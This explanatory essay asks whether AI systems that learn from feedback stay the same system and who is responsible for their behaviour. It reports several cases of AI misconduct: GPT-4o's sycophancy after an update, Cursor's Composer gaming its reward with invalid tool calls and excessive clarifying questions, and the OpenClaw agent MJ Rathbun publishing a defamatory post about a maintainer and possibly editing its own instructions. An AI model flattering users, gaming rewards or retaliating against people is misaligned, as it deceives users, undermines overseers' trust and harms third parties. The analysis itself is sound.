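# Whether an AI system that learns from feedback becomes a different agent, and when its original operator stops being responsible

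## Learning systems, the people behind them, and kinds of responsibility

A learning system is an AI system whose behaviour changes after release because of what happens in use. The change may come from further training on users' reactions, adjustments a customer makes, or notes the system stores and reads later. This raises two questions: whether it is still the same system its developer tested and released, and who is responsible for what it does now.

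In an invented case, a software firm builds a tool that ranks job applicants, and a chain of shops buys it to fill sales and warehouse jobs. Before release, the firm tests the tool and finds that it recommends 40 of every 100 men and 38 of every 100 women. The chain's recruiters use it daily and correct rankings they disagree with. A monthly update, which the firm designed and the chain switched on, retrains the tool on their corrections. Many recruiters mark down applicants who have gaps in their work history or ask for fixed hours. Nobody mentions sex, and the application form does not ask for it. But among the chain's applicants, more women than men have such gaps, and after two years the tool still recommends 40 of every 100 men but only 26 of every 100 women. A woman whom it has ranked near the bottom three times complains.

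US regulators have a rule of thumb for such differences. They divide one group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, and a ratio below 0.8 can bring an investigation if the difference is also statistically significant. The tool's ratio was 0.95 on release and is 0.65 two years later. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained the records of pymetrics, a company whose algorithms screened applicants for 156 employers. Over all applications together, Black applicants' selection rate was about 0.90 of white applicants', but roughly one job in ten had a ratio below 0.8. An average over all of a developer's customers can therefore hide what has happened to one customer's copy.

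The invented tool resembles products already on sale. More than 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants, according to Bommasani and colleagues, and some of the newer products adapt as recruiters use them. The recruiting newsletter ERE Weekly reports that LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant became available to all customers in September 2025 and adjusts over time to each recruiter and organisation. In *LinkedIn Debuts AI Agent to Streamline Recruiting Tasks*, an article from the US human-resources association SHRM, a LinkedIn executive says the assistant continuously learns each recruiter's preferences from feedback. "Learning" here can mean two rather different things.

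### How a system learns, before and after release

The core of the ranking tool is a model, a mathematical function that takes in an application and outputs a score. The score depends on the model's weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. A training program sets the weights, rather than a person writing them by hand. It repeatedly runs the model on examples, measures how far the outputs are from the wanted ones, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The model therefore depends heavily on the examples. Pymetrics, which scored applicants on how they played a set of online games, trained a model for each client. It used the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role as examples of success, and random profiles from its database as the contrast. The client chose the employees, so it helped shape the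 model before any applicants were scored.

An AI model does nothing until it is part of a system, and *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a useful boundary between the two. The model is the trained weights together with their architecture, which is the exact layout of the calculations that use the weights. The system is one or more models plus whatever connects them to the world, such as an interface, standing instructions, filters or a database that the model can consult. Somebody can therefore change the system a good deal without changing the model.

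Release is when people outside the developer's laboratory begin to use the system. The released version is the system as it stood when the developer tested it and a customer first put it to use, and all later versions are compared with it. Sun and colleagues note that in most products the weights stay fixed after release. In a learning system, some part of the system keeps changing in response to feedback, which is any signal from use that alters later behaviour. A rating, a recruiter's correction or the outcome of a task can be feedback, but a complaint that is filed away and never affects the system is not.

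Feedback can change a system's behaviour through fine-tuning or memory. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, and it changes the weights, as in the shop chain's monthly update. Memory is text or data that the system stores and reads back later, and it can change behaviour without changing the weights. Bodigutla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), researchers at LinkedIn, tried both on simulated recruiters in *Procedure Inference as Memory*. In one arm, they had a language model write a short procedure for interpreting a recruiter's decisions, score it by how often it matched what the recruiter did next, and revise it twice, all without changing any weights. In the other, they used the same score as a reward in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, and this changed the weights of the model that writes the procedures. A procedure might record that a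 recruiter who used to reject people for living in the wrong place has begun to accept them, and so probably no longer minds about location. Such guesses will sometimes be wrong, and Bodigutla and colleagues point out that a wrong inference may persist and affect later interactions, which is roughly what happens in the shop chain.

Biased feedback can also build on itself. *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (2025) presents a simplified mathematical model of hiring under affinity bias, the tendency to favour people like oneself. In the model, each person hired in effect joins the committee that judges the next candidates, so early choices bias later ones.

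A tool's results can also change without any learning. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied the tool that recommends candidates to recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Jobindex had trained it on candidates' reactions to earlier approaches from recruiters, and did not retrain it during the 27 months of the study. Women were under-represented among its top recommendations, where the ratio of women's rate to men's averaged 0.70, but the ratio rose gradually over the period. Because the model had not changed, Kaya and Bogers suggest that the rise came from a change in the mix of CVs in the database. Anyone who attributes the shop chain's figures to two years of corrections first has to rule out a similar change in who applied.

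### The people involved, and the program

The software firm is the developer because it builds and releases the system. The shop chain is the operator because it runs the system for its own purposes. Its recruiters are users, who work with the tool every day but did not choose it and cannot withdraw it. The applicants are the people the tool affects, and most of them never see it.

A modifier is someone other than the developer who changes a released system. If the chain had hired a consultant to fine-tune the tool on its old personnel files, the consultant would clearly be a modifier. The actual case is less clear because no single party made the change alone. The recruiters supply the corrections, the chain switched on the update, and the firm wrote the software that turns corrections into new weights.

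The original operator is whoever answered for the system when it first went into use, often the developer and sometimes a customer. Here the firm answered for how it built and tested the tool, and the chain answered for using it on real applicants, so who counts as the original operator depends on the duty in question.

*Article 3*, the European Commission's official online text of the definitions in the EU AI Act, calls the developer a "provider" and the operator a "deployer". (In product liability law, the developer is a "manufacturer".) A company is also a provider if it has somebody else develop a system and then puts it into service under its own name. The shop chain would have been a provider if it had ordered the tool from a contractor and branded it as its own. The Act uses "operator" more broadly, to cover providers, deployers, importers and distributors. Its definition of an AI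 system allows for learning but doesn't require it, stating that a system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment".

Developers and journalists now call many AI systems "agents". The word is harmless in the minimal sense of a program that selects actions towards a goal. Sun and colleagues describe AI agents similarly, as systems that interact with an environment, typically keep some memory from one step to the next, and choose actions in pursuit of goals. The ranking tool only just qualifies, because it only orders a list. It would qualify easily if it also wrote to candidates and booked their interviews.

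None of this requires the program to be conscious or to understand what a job is. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) go further in *How to Count AIs*, arguing that the law should impose duties and penalties directly on AI agents because such agents make decisions that no human reviews. Even this argument rests on practical grounds, and they say it does not depend on AIs being conscious or sentient.

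### The identity question and the responsibility question

"The same" has two meanings in ordinary speech. A pan that was cold this morning and is hot now is still the same pan. It has kept its numerical identity, meaning it is one and the same thing over time. Two new pans from one production line are also "the same" because nobody could tell them apart, but they are separate objects. They share only qualitative identity, or exact similarity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* (2005), the source of the hot and cold pan example, describes ordinary change as a thing remaining numerically the same while having different properties at different times.

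Because software is so easy to copy, it is easy to confuse a tool that has changed with a different tool. Suppose that a hotel group bought the ranking tool on the same day as the shop chain and switched the monthly update off. Two years later, the hotel group's copy is still identical to the released version, and the shop chain's is not. But the shop chain's copy has been in use in its offices all along, and each month's version developed from the last. Counting how many of its rankings have changed measures how much it differs from the released version, but does not by itself show that the chain has a different tool.

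For many practical purposes a humbler matter counts for more than numerical identity, namely whether the firm's test before release still tells anyone how the tool behaves. Where it no longer does, there is a material difference between the two versions. The shop chain's tool has reached that point, at least in its treatment of women. It may nevertheless be the same tool. (EU product law has a separate notion, substantial modification, for changes that bring fresh legal duties.)

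Who is responsible for a thing is a separate question from whether it is still the same thing, and either can change without the other. When a woman sells her car, the car is the same but the buyer must now keep it roadworthy. A hire company that scraps a car and replaces it is responsible for the new one just as it was for the old. So the firm might still be responsible for the shop chain's tool even if two years of corrections have made it a new tool. It might also have stopped being responsible even though the tool is the same, perhaps because the chain has bought the software outright and taken over its upkeep.

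The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose definition of an AI system underlies the EU's, said in 2024 that its definition deliberately leaves out liability and responsibility, as Sun and colleagues report. Arbel and colleagues draw a related distinction between two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification ties each act of an AI to a human being, and bears on responsibility. "Thick" identification distinguishes one AI agent from another, which is closer to the identity question. But they worry mainly about crowds of copies that split and merge, whereas the shop chain has a single tool that changes slowly.

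### What "responsible" can mean

The woman who complained may want to know what went wrong, to see someone blamed, to have her application looked at again, or to be paid. People use "responsible" for all of these, but whoever is responsible in one sense may not be responsible in another. In 1968, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four senses of the word. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) adapt Hart's list to AI in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*.

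Something is causally responsible for a harm if it helped bring the harm about, as a storm can be for a broken roof. In the shop chain, the recruiters' corrections, the monthly update and the chain's decision to leave it running all helped cause the unfair rankings. The tool was also a cause, but being a cause doesn't imply blame.

Moral blame requires more. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call it culpability and tie it to intention, knowledge or control. On their account, a person is to blame for a wrong if she intended it, foresaw it or could have prevented it, and has no justification or excuse. A recruiter who marked women down on purpose would be to blame, but one who only disliked gaps in a CV, and had no idea what the update did with her corrections, has at least a partial excuse. Everyone involved may have an excuse. When a harm seems to warrant blame but nobody meets the conditions for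 it, philosophers speak of a responsibility gap.

A person who has done nothing blameworthy can still have a duty to put things right, just as a guest who trips and breaks a vase ought to offer to replace it. Whoever was at fault, the shop chain holds the old applications and could look again at the women it turned down, while the firm is better placed to repair the model. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add duties that are lighter than blame and easy to overlook. One is accountability, the duty to explain one's reasons and actions, which the chain owes the applicant if she asks why she was rejected. Another is what they call active responsibility, the duty of the people who design and use a system to prevent it from harming others. In the shop chain, this might have required only comparing the figures for men and women every few months.

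Legal liability is a consequence that a legal system imposes, usually an obligation to pay. Its three main forms differ in what the injured person has to prove.

Fault liability requires proof of a wrong, typically carelessness. The applicant would have to show that the firm or the chain failed to take reasonable care, for instance by letting the update run for two years without checking it.

Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm even if no one proves carelessness. If such a rule covered the ranking tool, the applicant would still have to show that the tool had harmed her in a way the rule covers, but the firm could not avoid liability by proving that it had been careful.

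Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong done by someone else, such as an employer's liability for an employee's wrong. If a recruiter deliberately turned women away while doing her job, the chain could have to pay for her wrong even if its managers knew nothing about it. Vicarious liability does not apply as readily to the tool's own rankings, because it requires that someone has committed a wrong, and under current law a computer program cannot commit one.

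## How feedback changes a system after release

The shop chain's ranking tool changed because a monthly update retrained it on recruiters' corrections. Feedback can also reach a released system in other ways. A developer may retrain its model on users' ratings, a system may update from live use every few hours, a customer may fine-tune a model on its own data, and a program may rewrite the notes and instructions it later reads. The route matters for responsibility because it largely determines who makes the change and who can stop it.

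### A developer retrains on users' ratings

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat assistant, lets users rate its replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A rating does not change the model immediately. OpenAI collects ratings from many users and can use them to adjust the model's weights when it trains the next version, which then replaces the old one for everyone. OpenAI's own staff run the training, test the result and decide whether to release it.

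*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes two stages of training. First, the model learns to imitate a broad set of good replies written by people or other models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. The signals may measure whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI's staff choose the signals and how much each one counts, and these choices shape how the trained model behaves.

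In April 2025, OpenAI combined several changes in an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The changes involved user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things, and one added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but the updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please people at the expense of honesty or good sense. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, stoked their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* mentions an experiment in which ChatGPT applauded acute psychotic episodes.

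A small calculation with invented figures shows how a signal that is useful on its own can have this effect. Suppose that the total reward for a reply is

Reward = (1 − w) × main score + w × rating

The main score covers everything the developer measured before, the rating is the score users tend to give, and w is the weight on the rating, between 0 and 1. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A frank reply has a main score of 0.8 and a rating of 0.5, while a flattering reply has a main score of 0.6 and a rating of 0.9.

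| Weight on the rating (w) | Reward for the frank reply | Reward for the flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 1/3 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The frank reply earns a reward of 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering one earns 0.6 + 0.3w, so they tie when w is one third. Training makes frank replies more likely when w is below one third and flattering replies more likely when it is above. Raising w from 0.3 to 0.4 therefore changes which reply training encourages, even though each reward changes by only 0.03. The value of w at which the rewards tie also depends on how much users prefer flattery. If users rated the frank reply 0.4 and the flattering one 1.0, the rewards would tie when w is one quarter.

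OpenAI's explanation has this form, though it gave no figures for its own weights. In an early assessment, it said the changes had together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It added that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

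Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never used the thumbs data this way before, after collecting it for a couple of years. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, he also thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests overrule human testers. However, OpenAI's first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described thumbs ratings as a normal part of how it teaches its models. Perhaps only their use as a separate reward was new.

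Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which put fixed sets of questions to the model, generally looked good, but none that counted towards the release decision measured sycophancy. Its safety evaluations dealt mostly with malicious users. In A/B tests, which give the new version to a small number of users and compare the results with the old one, people seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who talk to the model for a long time, said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among their measures, so the results partly reflected the same preference for agreeable answers that had helped to cause the sycophancy.

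OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users could have pressed thumbs-down or written custom instructions asking for blunter answers, but only OpenAI could withdraw the update.

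OpenAI also took responsibility for the change, writing that it was "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had "missed the mark". Users' ratings helped cause the change, but users could not have known what effect their ratings would have, and OpenAI did not blame them. The company explained what had happened, repaired the model, and promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, and to announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected little change, so people who relied on ChatGPT had no warning that their experience of the older version might no longer be a good guide to how it would behave.

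### A system updates every few hours from live use

OpenAI made about five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, a pace that leaves time to argue over each one. Cursor, an American company that sells an AI coding tool, changes its Composer model much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, published in March 2026 by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, describes a reinforcement learning (RL) cycle that takes about five hours.

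Software on a programmer's computer records how she responds to suggestions from Composer, Cursor's model. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) from these exchanges and turns them into rewards. For example, according to the online course Daily Dose of Data Science, a reward might depend on whether she keeps a suggested edit or sends a dissatisfied follow-up message. The training program uses the rewards to adjust all the model's weights, and Cursor tests the new version to check that it isn't significantly worse than the last. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and repeats the process with people's responses to it.

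Cursor trains on live use because a programmer is much harder to simulate than a programmer's computer, which developers can simulate quite faithfully. It updates the model quickly because reactions to an older version's suggestions are a poorer guide to what the current version should do, and training on them makes the model more likely to take a useful habit too far. In A/B tests on Composer 1.5, the rate at which edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-ups from users fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, but Cursor can repeat the cycle several times a day.

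Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its reward, which researchers call reward hacking. Composer calls tools to do things like read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded every training example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures then didn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad results.

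In the other, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it was not penalized for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the programmer to clarify. Programmers sometimes want such questions, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too often, and without a correction Composer would soon have been editing much less. Staff noticed the trend while monitoring the model and changed the reward function.

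Jackson and colleagues accept that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, but argue that it also makes hacks harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and complain, so each hack in effect becomes a bug report. This argument has some force in programming, where an edit either stays in the code or does not. It is weaker as a general defence, because ChatGPT's test users liked the sycophantic version. Even at Cursor, the reward was reinforcing excessive clarifying questions, and staff discovered the problem because they were watching the figures.

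Cursor controls every step of this cycle except users' reactions. A programmer who rejects an edit helps to train the model but has no say in how the rejection changes it. Cursor's staff can hold back a version or change the reward, and they found and repaired both faults. But one version every five hours would make 144 in a 30-day month, and experts could hardly give each one the hands-on testing that OpenAI's experts gave a single update. Cursor checks for significant declines from one version to the next, so a slow drift might pass every check.

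Cursor is also exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations or types of work. Two of its customers could then end up with models that behave differently, like the shop chain and the hotel group, but within days.

An older case is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, known as the classic example of a system that learned bad behaviour from its users. Microsoft put Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and shut it down within 16 hours, according to the online magazine Mind Matters (2018). By then Tay had denied the Holocaust and insulted a well-known game developer. *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) quotes Microsoft describing Tay as "a machine learning project" and linking some of its responses to its learning.

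It is doubtful that Tay learned much. It had a "repeat after me" function, and Mind Matters reports that many of the nastiest of its more than 96,000 tweets were copies of what users had typed. Copying on command is not learning, because it need not change the system. Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, argued on his blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) that the root cause was poor software testing. According to flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me*, he believed that Tay used ALICE, an open-source library of conversation rules, or something like it, and that Microsoft had failed to remove the repeat rule.

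Some of Tay's offensive replies were "organic" rather than copied, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016). Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Trust Case Study 1* (2025), teaching material from the University of Texas, contains a possible example. A user wrote to Tay that Jews had probably carried out the 9/11 attacks, adding that he did not really know, and Tay soon tweeted the claim as fact. Tay may have learned the claim, or it may only have shortened a recent message. Microsoft did not disclose the exact flaw, so Tay is poor evidence about how quickly a system can pick up bad conduct from its users.

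Microsoft deleted offensive tweets by its chatbot Tay, suspended the experiment and apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), though it blamed a "coordinated attack" by some users. It still had a duty to put things right, even though those users had acted maliciously.

### A customer fine-tunes a model on its own data

OpenAI, Cursor and Microsoft each changed their own product. A customer can instead take a finished model and train it further on its own material, such as old contracts or letters to clients. The customer picks the examples, and the training changes some or all of the model's weights. A customer that has a copy of the weights can run the training itself, or it can pay a company to do it. That company can refuse the job, but a developer that has published its weights for download cannot take them back and may never learn what a customer has done with them.

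If a consultant fine-tuned the shop chain's tool on old personnel files, and the chain had mostly hired young men for its warehouses, the tool would tend to favour applicants who resembled them. The software firm would never have seen the files that caused this.

Cursor's Composer is a real example on a much larger scale. Chowdhry (2026) reports in *Cursor* that Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, starts from the same open-source weights as Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a page from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, outlines how Cursor took an open-source base, trained it further, and then specialised it for the way people actually use Cursor. Another company, Fireworks, supplied the computing infrastructure.

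Several routes can therefore change the same model in turn. One company trains the base weights, another decides what further training should reward, and the reactions of programmers who had no part in either decision then change the weights again. A dangerous habit in the finished model may come from the base model or from the later training. Cursor is well placed to find out which, since it can run the base model and its own version on the same tasks and see whether both have the habit. Moonshot could test the base model, but it does not have Cursor's training data or reward function.

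Cursor sold the modified model under its own name and at first did not say whose model it had modified. A commenter on the programming forum Hacker News quotes a statement, apparently from Cursor, that it had used "a Kimi base" and that leaving this out of its blog posts "was a miss". It seems right that Cursor, rather than the original developer, gave the explanation, because Cursor had chosen the base model and decided how to change it. Whether a company that modifies a model also takes over the developer's legal duties depends partly on how large the change is.

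### The weights stay fixed but the notes change

Each time an AI agent runs, the program around the model assembles a text for it to read, usually made up of standing instructions, stored notes and the current request. If the program can also save notes or edit the instructions, what happens in one session affects the next. The program itself writes these changes to a file, often with nobody watching, and they may include a user's remark, a web page or the outcome of a task. Whoever runs the program can read, correct or delete the file.

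In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a free library for drawing graphs with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because the project requires every contribution to involve a human who understands the code. The agent then looked up his past work and personal information and published a post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and guarding a "little fiefdom". Shambaugh describes the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) and says the post presented invented details as fact.

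The agent MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model act by itself on someone's computer and across the internet. The agent's personality came from a text file called SOUL.md, which described it as a "scientific programming God". The file included the instructions "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", along with one not to be an asshole. It ended with the line "This file is yours to evolve" and an instruction to update it. An earlier line included a request to tell the user about any change.

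The agent's operator came forward anonymously after six days. In an account that Shambaugh reprinted in the fourth post of The Shamblog's series, the operator described the project as "a kind of social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator said they gave the agent very little guidance, mostly in replies of five to ten words. When it reported a comment, they usually told it to respond without asking. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was posted. When the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator replied, "you should act more professional".

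The operator was vague about whether the agent had rewritten its own instructions. In a passage quoted by a commenter on Hacker News, the operator could not say which version of the agent's model had introduced or altered the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". The operator had connected the agent early on to Moltbook, a website where AI agents post messages to one another, and assumed that the instructions had drifted there. The operator has an interest in the answer, and no log of changes to the instructions has come to light to support this guess.

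Shambaugh put the probability that the agent wrote the attack with little involvement from the operator at 75%, that the operator directed or approved it at 20%, and that a human was only pretending to be an AI at 5%. The timing supports the first explanation, since the code request, the attack and a later apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, and the long posts appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written them by hand. That explanation is less certain because the operator is anonymous and nobody can check the account.

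The 75% covers two possible histories of the instruction file, and Shambaugh did not divide it between them. The operator may have written the combative lines, since "Your a scientific programming God!" and "1st ammendment" look like human mistakes and the agent was supposed to report any edits it made. Or the agent may have added such lines gradually, as it is invited to do in OpenClaw's standard file, and many other lines read like AI prose. Shambaugh thinks the operator most likely supplied several lines and the agent made some edits and additions.

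In a Hacker News comment, someone who appears to be Shambaugh argues that random drift would be worse than deliberate steering, because it would show how easily an agent can end up behaving like this. That difference is important for safety research but matters less for deciding who is responsible. An operator who wrote the lines chose to run a combative agent, while one who did not know where they came from had given a program public accounts, let it rewrite its own instructions and failed to keep track of the result. The faults differ, but the operator is responsible either way, and also left the agent running for six days after the attack.

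Hardly anyone besides the operator could have stopped the agent. The operator switched between models from several companies, so none of them could see everything the agent was doing. OpenClaw runs on people's own computers, and Shambaugh points out that no central company can switch its agents off. He writes that, in theory, whoever deployed an agent is responsible for what it does, but the apology he got was anonymous. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes it: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and it is no longer active on GitHub, the site where it had offered its code. This is not a responsibility gap in the philosophers' sense, because somebody may well meet the conditions for blame, even though the public does not know who it is.

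### Whether a change in memory counts as learning

Some legal scholars would say that MJ Rathbun had not learned anything, even if it rewrote its own instructions. In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) examine eleven descriptions of AI agents by governments, regulators and others, and object to those that say agents learn and remember. They argue that a standard agent runs on a frozen model, whose weights do not change after release. Its supposed memory is an ordinary operation in which the program either pastes a record of earlier exchanges into the text the model reads, or searches a database for relevant documents and adds those, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. Neither changes the weights, so neither is learning in the machine-learning sense.

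They worry that the word "evolve" could mislead lawmakers. A legislator who believes that agents evolve by themselves may demand a new certification, impact assessment or registration when "the system has not changed at all". The legislator may also overlook the decisions that do matter, such as what data to store, what the search should retrieve, and what standing instructions to give the model for using it.

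The argument is right about the model but not about the system, if the system includes the instructions and databases around the model, as it does in the definition by Sun and colleagues. Leaving chance aside, an agent's output can be written as

y = f(x, m)

where x is the current request, m is the text that the program adds from its files, and f is the frozen model. Osmond and Jego show that f stays the same. The people who deal with the agent are affected by y, though, and y can change for the same request whenever m does.

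There is good evidence that a system's behavior can change when only its written instructions do. In a LinkedIn experiment, Bodigutla and colleagues revised only a written procedure. OpenAI first responded to the sycophantic GPT-4o by editing its system prompt, and says that this quickly reduced much of the harm, before the old weights were restored. If a developer can improve a model's conduct with a few lines of instructions, an agent that edits its own instructions can presumably make its conduct worse. MJ Rathbun would be the most vivid example, but only if the agent itself wrote the instructions that made its conduct worse.

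Osmond and Jego partly accept this. They call the decisions about storage, retrieval and instructions "consequential", and their proposed definition of agentic AI includes "adapting its behaviour based on human feedback". But they also call those decisions static, which is true of an agent whose instructions only the developer or operator can write, but wrong for a file that the program itself can edit. After a month, that file may contain something that no person ever decided on.

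The objection to automatic re-certification still has force. An agent that stores a user's time zone has changed only trivially, and nobody should have to certify it again for that. This is because the change is small, and it would be true whether the change were stored in a file or in the model's weights. A fine-tuning run that alters almost nothing would be just as poor a reason for a new certificate, while a single new instruction might be a good one. It would make more sense to base re-certification on whether the system's behaviour has changed materially, whichever part of it has changed.

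Files have a practical advantage over weights because people can read them. Shambaugh could publish a comparison of MJ Rathbun's instructions with OpenClaw's standard ones, and anyone can see which lines differ. But the comparison does not show when a line was added or who wrote it. That would have required the operator to keep dated copies and a record of who or what made each edit.

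## Measuring how far a system has moved from the released version

Anyone who has kept a copy of the released version can measure the distance between its weights and the current ones, count how many answers differ when both versions get the same prompts, or repeat the safety and fairness tests from before release. These measures often give different results. A small change in the weights can change a model's behavior widely, and a system can keep its old test scores while treating a few people much worse.

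### Distance between weights

Suppose a model has n weights. The developer can pair each old value with its new one and calculate the straight-line distance between the two versions:

distance = √[(new₁ − old₁)² + (new₂ − old₂)² + … + (newₙ − oldₙ)²]

A simpler measure is the share of weights that training left unchanged. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) calculated this for published models in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, counting a weight as unchanged if its values before and after training differed by no more than 0.00001. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, compared with only 6% to 15% for ordinary fine-tuning on example answers.

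Reinforcement learning can change a model substantially even when it alters few of the weights. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time, and the resulting models did at least as well on every task as the fully trained ones. The share of weights left unchanged depends heavily on the training data. One method, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, left 81.4% of weights unchanged when the data resembled what the model already wrote, and about 7% when it did not.

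The straight-line distance is no easier to interpret. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model one example at a time, either adjusting all its weights or using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Adjusting all the weights on a single example moved the model by 0.000013, while LoRA took 256 examples to move it about as far. A customer who reports a tiny distance may therefore have taught the model very little, or may have taught it a lot using LoRA.

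Weight distance is most useful when it is zero, because the model itself has not changed and any new behaviour must come from the instructions, the memory, the other software or the people using it. An agent such as MJ Rathbun can rewrite its whole instruction file without changing the weights, so the distance stays at zero. Customers who use a model over the internet cannot calculate the distance, because the developer keeps the weights private.

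### Changed answers on fixed prompts

Anyone who can use both versions can give them the same prompts and calculate

share changed = prompts with a different answer ÷ all prompts

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) applied this measure, which they call mismatch, to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. They compared final answers and ignored differences in wording.

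Between the March and June versions of GPT-4, accuracy on questions from the US medical licensing exam fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of the answers changed. The change in accuracy is only the difference between gains and losses. If no answer went from one wrong option to another, 8.2% of the answers went from right to wrong and 4.0% from wrong to right. The gap was larger for GPT-3.5, whose accuracy fell by 0.8 points while 27.9% of its answers changed. A hospital that had checked the March version question by question could not have relied on those results in June, even though the overall score had hardly moved.

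A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so some of its answers change by chance. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a set of opinion-poll questions and found that 27% of its answers differed between the March and June versions. When they ran the same version twice, 2.8% of answers changed for March and 7.0% for June. Most of the 27% was therefore real drift, but a difference of 3% might have been due to chance.

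The result also depends on what counts as an answer. Chen and colleagues asked for computer code and submitted the whole reply to an automatic checker. The share of GPT-4's replies that passed fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. When the extra text was removed, the pass rate rose from 52% to 70%. The June version would therefore have been much worse for a company that fed the replies straight into other software, but better for a programmer who copied out the code.

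The study's first version drew attention because it seemed to show that GPT-4 was losing ability. The commentary *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that this interpretation confused capability (what a model can do with suitable prompting) with behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt). The study had tested whether GPT-4 could identify primes using 500 numbers, all of them prime. When the commentators tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of them prime and the June version called nearly all of them composite. The apparent loss of mathematical skill was therefore mostly a change in which answer GPT-4 usually guessed.

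Chen and colleagues then added their own composite numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The results probably differ because the commentators had excluded numbers with small factors, whereas Chen and colleagues drew from all composites, including even numbers that the March version easily recognised as composite. By June, GPT-4 called 98.7% of the numbers composite, and its average reply had shrunk from 638 characters to 4, although the prompt asked it to reason step by step.

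The criticism defeats the claim that GPT-4 had become less able. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to call either model better or worse in general. But whether a system differs materially from its released version depends on how it behaves. If the shop chain's tool ranks an applicant near the bottom, it doesn't help her that the tool could have ranked her fairly with a different prompt.

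### Testing whether two versions are the same

A statistical test can separate real changes from chance. The tester gives both versions the same prompts many times and measures how much the two sets of answers differ. She then mixes all the answers, splits them at random into two new sets, measures the difference again, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. If the versions are the same, the original difference should be similar to the random ones. The p-value is the share of random splits in which the two sets differ at least as much as the original sets did, and by convention a value below 0.05 counts as evidence of a change.

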